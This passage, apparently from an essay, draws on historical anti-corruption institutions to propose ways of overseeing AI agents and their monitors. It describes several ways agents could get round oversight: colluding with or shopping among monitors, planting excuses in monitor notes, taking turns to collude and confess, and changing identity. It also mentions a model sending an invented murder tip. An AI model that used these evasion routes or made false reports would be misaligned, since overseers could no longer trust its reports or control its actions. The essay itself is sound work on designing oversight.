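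where ln is the natural logarithm. A second family therefore goes with 3.2 points more literacy, but an eighth with only 0.6. Chiefdoms with more families were also slightly closer to the railway and the main towns. Controlling for geography reduced the education estimates by roughly a fifth.

Control of land may explain part of the difference. Where there were more families, farmers less often needed the chief's permission to use a plot. A family could also lose an election because of misrule. In Lower Banta in 2009, the Margai family lost the chieftaincy because people thought the previous chief had favoured his relatives in legal disputes. In some diamond areas, however, families competed mainly for control of the diamonds, so rivals were not necessarily reformers.

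Where chiefs had fewer rival families, people were more likely to say that authority deserved more respect, and they went to more community meetings and did more communal work. People might be expected to resent these chiefs, but Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that powerful chiefs controlled the meetings, and that villagers who depended on a chief for land had reason to support him. One chief said of his people's votes, "if I say left they go left". Villagers organising to defend themselves against a strong chief could also explain the meetings and communal work, but not the greater respect for authority.

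A government that relied on opinion surveys would therefore have mistaken the worst chiefs for the best. Overseers could make the same mistake if they judged a monitor by how few complaints it drew from employees who need its approval to do their work.

### Monitors from rival developers

A company can create rivalry by using monitors from two developers and giving more work to whichever does better on planted tests. The prospect of losing work affects the firm that sells a monitor, even if it doesn't affect the monitor itself. Nobody has tested whether the pattern in Sierra Leone carries over, but if it does, most of the benefit would come from adding a second supplier.

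Two monitors that read the same transcripts also help overseers estimate how much both have missed. Suppose that one finds 80 real cases, the other finds 60, and 48 cases are on both lists. The second monitor found 60% of the first one's cases. If it found the same share of all cases, the total is

80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

Together the monitors found 92 cases, so about eight remain. But models from different developers share many errors, so their lists overlap more. If there were 100 cases and the overlap were 56, the same calculation would give a total of 86. The overseers would think two cases remained when 16 did.

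A second monitor could also hear appeals. Before 1896, a person in a dispute with a Sierra Leonean chief could appeal to a neighbouring one, but the protectorate weakened this right. If one monitor blocks an agent's action, the agent could similarly ask for another's verdict, as long as the overseers choose the second monitor. Otherwise the agent could look for the most lenient one.

Adding a rival monitor roughly doubles the cost of reading transcripts and gives a second company access to confidential ones. People also have to settle the monitors' disagreements. If the two disagree on 1% of 100,000 transcripts a day, that is 1,000 cases a day.

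### Rewards for informing

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the measures people use against cartels and corrupt officials and proposes an AI version of each. One is to give agents a bounty for exposing collusion by others, once an overseer has verified the report.

The difficulty is that agents may file false reports to collect the money or to harm a competitor. Suppose that an upheld report earns *B* and a rejected one costs *F*. An agent that cares only about this payment will report whenever it thinks the chance of being upheld is above

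*F* / (*B* + *F*).

With a bounty of 100 for a correct report and a penalty of 25 for a wrong one, the agent reports any suspicion with more than a 20% chance of being right, so reviewers might reject up to four reports for each one they uphold. A penalty of 400 raises the threshold to 80%, so the agent does not report a suspicion that is 70% likely to be right.

Competition authorities also offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. The offer works partly by making the members distrust one another. Suppose that each of two colluding agents gains 30 per round, and that if one confesses, the other loses 200. If *c* is the chance that the other will confess in a given round, staying silent is worthwhile only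 while

30 × (1 − *c*) > 200 × *c*,

or while *c* is below about 13%. A modest suspicion is enough to break up the cartel.

Two copies of one model may not have that suspicion, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. Agents from different developers would probably find one another harder to predict. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and others in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion between language models. They also warn that agents could exploit a generous leniency scheme by taking turns to collude and confess.

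### Officials who could not serve at home

The Qing dynasty tried to keep officials from forming local ties. Under the rule of avoidance, an official could not serve in his home province or a neighbouring one, and he usually moved to a new post after about three years. According to a Columbia University guide to Qing government, an official might leave before he really understood the area. If learning a county took a year, a magistrate with a three-year term would know it well for two-thirds of his time there. Halving the term would cut that to one-third.

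When a magistrate was rotated, the people beneath him mostly stayed. *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* (2025) describes lower-ranking officials whom the central government had not selected directly. They outnumbered the magistrates, often stayed in office longer, and knew the local dialect and who held power. A new magistrate had to rely on them and on his office's clerks to learn what was going on. Rotation therefore weakened his local ties but not theirs, and it shifted some of his power to people the emperor supervised less closely.

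Spain rotated the judges on its governing councils in the Americas every five years and barred them from marrying local women or owning property in the territory they governed. But when the Crown needed money, it sold exemptions from all these rules, according to Guardado's *Corruption and the Value of Public Office* (2018).

### Rotating AI monitors

An AI company can rotate its monitors much faster by starting a new instance for every transcript. Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating model versions and oversight arrangements so that agents cannot learn the weaknesses of one fixed monitor.

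Suppose a company has three monitors, each unable to detect a different kind of misconduct, and picks one at random each day. If one of these kinds of misconduct occurs on five days, it goes undetected only if the monitor that can't detect it is on duty all five days, which has a probability of (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%. A single permanent monitor might never detect it. Rotation helps much less with a single irreversible act, which still has a one-in-three chance of going undetected.

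A fresh monitor also lacks knowledge of the case. For example, it may not know that a person has already investigated a suspicious file transfer and found it harmless. The company can keep notes for each new monitor to read, but the notes then take the place of the permanent clerk, because every new monitor starts from them. A mistake in the notes, or an excuse that an agent inserted, affects all later verdicts.

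Overseers can reduce this danger by preventing agents from writing in the notes. They can also have some instances judge the same transcript without the notes. If the verdicts often differ, a person should read the notes.

### Secret letters to the emperor

Rotation did not reveal what officials left out of their reports to the emperor. Censors, whose duty was to investigate and accuse other officials, could report some of it. But in the early Qing, the ordinary system for official documents was slow and prone to leaks, according to the National Palace Museum's *The Power Behind Secret Palace Memorials*. The Kangxi emperor, who ruled until 1722, therefore let selected officials write to him privately. According to Academia Sinica's *Palace Memorial*, the official wrapped his letter in yellow silk and had a trusted household servant carry it to the capital, bypassing the office that handled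 other reports. The emperor wrote his answer on the letter in red ink and returned it to the official.

The privacy of the letters encouraged officials to report things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. According to The World of Chinese's *Court Confidential*, Kangxi asked certain officials about his heir's conduct and removed him from the succession after they described a prince out of control. Columbia University credits the letters with giving Qing emperors more accurate reports than earlier dynasties had received. Provincial governors and some of their subordinates could both write to the emperor, so a governor who hid a bad harvest risked being contradicted by someone he could not identify. The secrecy also protected false accusers, because people could not answer accusations they did not know about.

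The channel depended on how much the emperor could read. Energetic emperors read most of the letters themselves or had a small committee help them. Kangxi's successor, Yongzheng, allowed more officials to write, which brought in more information but also more work. The more an emperor relied on helpers, the more they could influence what he noticed, as the Ming secretaries had done with their draft replies. In the historian Maura Dykstra's contested account, which *Was There an Administrative Revolution* reviews, routine paperwork also grew as the Qing court kept adding reporting rules to discipline local officials.

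### End-of-term reviews in the Spanish Empire

Spain gave its subjects a chance to complain when an official left office. A thirteenth-century Castilian law code required judges to stay for 50 days after their term so that people they had harmed could bring claims. The Crown extended this review, later called the *residencia*, to its American colonies from 1501. According to Burkholder's *Residencia*, a special judge announced when and where he would hear accusations, listened to the official's defence and passed sentence. For district officials, the judge was often the man taking over the post.

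Burkholder considers the effect "often nil", since appeals were common and officials rarely served their full punishment. Heredia López (2022), in *El juicio de residencia en Castilla e Indias en el Antiguo Régimen*, reports that the great majority of officials passed their reviews, based on 1,394 reviews from Castile between 1558 and 1658. Witnesses kept quiet out of fear or friendship, and a new official had reason to be lenient with his predecessor because his own successor would later judge him. *Asking Witnesses About Corruptions* finds that witnesses in Lima rarely incriminated judges who had largely ignored the laws on their conduct. Some accusations were also false, since powerful residents could use the hearings to take revenge on an honest official.

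Heredia López objects that verdicts are a poor measure of whether the reviews worked. An official who expected a review might have behaved better, and an acquittal would not show this. Some reviews also ended in large fines, dismissal or death sentences.

The prices of colonial offices provide better evidence. Between 1674 and 1751 the Crown sold provincial governorships, and buyers presumably paid more for posts they expected to be more profitable. The judges on the regional council could confirm or overturn the result of a review, and the mix of career judges and men who had bought their seats varied. Guardado used deaths on the councils to isolate the effect of their membership. A 10% increase in the share of Spanish career judges was associated with prices about 18% lower.

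Buyers evidently expected stricter judges to cost them money. The councils also heard appeals and could investigate a governor during his term, so this effect cannot be attributed to the end-of-term review alone. *Venality in a Hierarchical Bureaucracy*, Guardado's JOP blog summary of her later research on Peru, adds that uprisings were much more likely when men who had bought their seats dominated the council. These judges often went into business with the governors they were supposed to oversee.

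An AI company can hold a similar review when it replaces a monitor, by having another model reread some of the old transcripts. This review does not depend on witnesses, who might change their stories out of fear. The choice of reviewer still matters, because a newer version of the same model may miss the same problems as its predecessor, even though it has no favour to return.

### Letting agents report past their monitor

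Developers could give agents a tool for messaging a person without going through the monitor. Some agents would probably use it, since those that made peace in Anthropic's rewriting experiment often asked a person to step in. The message has to reach someone with no stake in the matter. When Rauch warned about the interpreter Boubou Penda, he wrote to Noirot, Boubou's patron, and got a reprimand.

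False alarms would be common unless agents were very accurate. Suppose that 100,000 jobs a day include ten serious cases, and that an agent on each job reports 60% of the serious cases and 0.5% of the harmless ones. People would receive six true reports and about 500 false ones each day. At 20 minutes per report, reading them would take about 21 full-time staff. An agent can also send a false report to people who have no way of knowing how it arose, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with its invented murder tip.

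Overseers could require two agents on the same job to report a problem separately. If the agents' errors were independent, only two or three false reports a day would remain, but if the agents were copies whose false alarms had a correlation of 0.5, about 250 would. The rule would also discard every true warning that only one agent reported. With independent agents, the six true reports would fall to between three and four. Overseers could recover some of the lost warnings by reading a random share of the reports made by only one agent.

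People can also bypass the monitor by reading some raw transcripts themselves. This provides a random check and teaches them what ordinary work looks like, which helps them judge the monitor's summaries. They should form their own view before they see the monitor's verdict, for the same reason that Prendergast's employer should hide her estimate until the employee has reported. Reading twenty transcripts a week would take one person less than seven hours.

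### Applying anti-collusion rules to AI

Idowu and colleagues did not test their proposals, but they list obstacles that could make them fail. The first is attribution, which means working out which agents took part in the collusion. Penalties and leniency both depend on it, but agents that match prices by watching one another leave no agreement to find. One alternative is to penalise the outcome. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and others in which pricing programs were penalised for charging more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. A real rule like this would also punish a seller with an honest reason to charge more.

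When a monitor protects an agent, overseers can more easily identify the monitor responsible, because the company's records show which monitor cleared each transcript. Overseers can't tell from those records whether the monitor colluded or made a mistake. They can replace it in either case, but they would need to know whether it colluded before relying on penalties or leniency to prevent collusion.

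Agents changing identity is mainly a problem between companies. A developer could make a small change to a banned model and release it under a new name with a clean record. Overseers within one company control the names and logs, so they can connect a new instance to its model and its past work. In an open market, regulators could penalise the firm that deploys the agent, since a firm cannot take on a new identity as easily. Neither approach gives a short-lived instance a reason to confess, because it may finish its task and stop running before anyone imposes a penalty.

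Agents that share a plan may be colluding, or they may be doing what their users want. Models with similar training can also act alike without coordinating. Idowu and colleagues say that overseers may need a separate standard of normal behaviour for each kind of work, and that nobody may know the standard for new uses of AI. Suspicious contact is much easier to recognise between a monitor and the agents it watches. A monitor that only reads transcripts has no need to talk to the agents, so overseers can forbid all contact and investigate any that occurs.

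Some of the measures also interfere with one another. Restricting messages between agents makes collusion harder, but it can also prevent an agent from reporting collusion it has seen. Giving agents temporary names stops them from forming lasting partnerships, but makes it harder to track which ones can be trusted. The tools for managing such conflicts are still at an early stage. In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it would like to fund work on detecting collusion, tracing failures to particular agents and making large groups of agents understandable to people.
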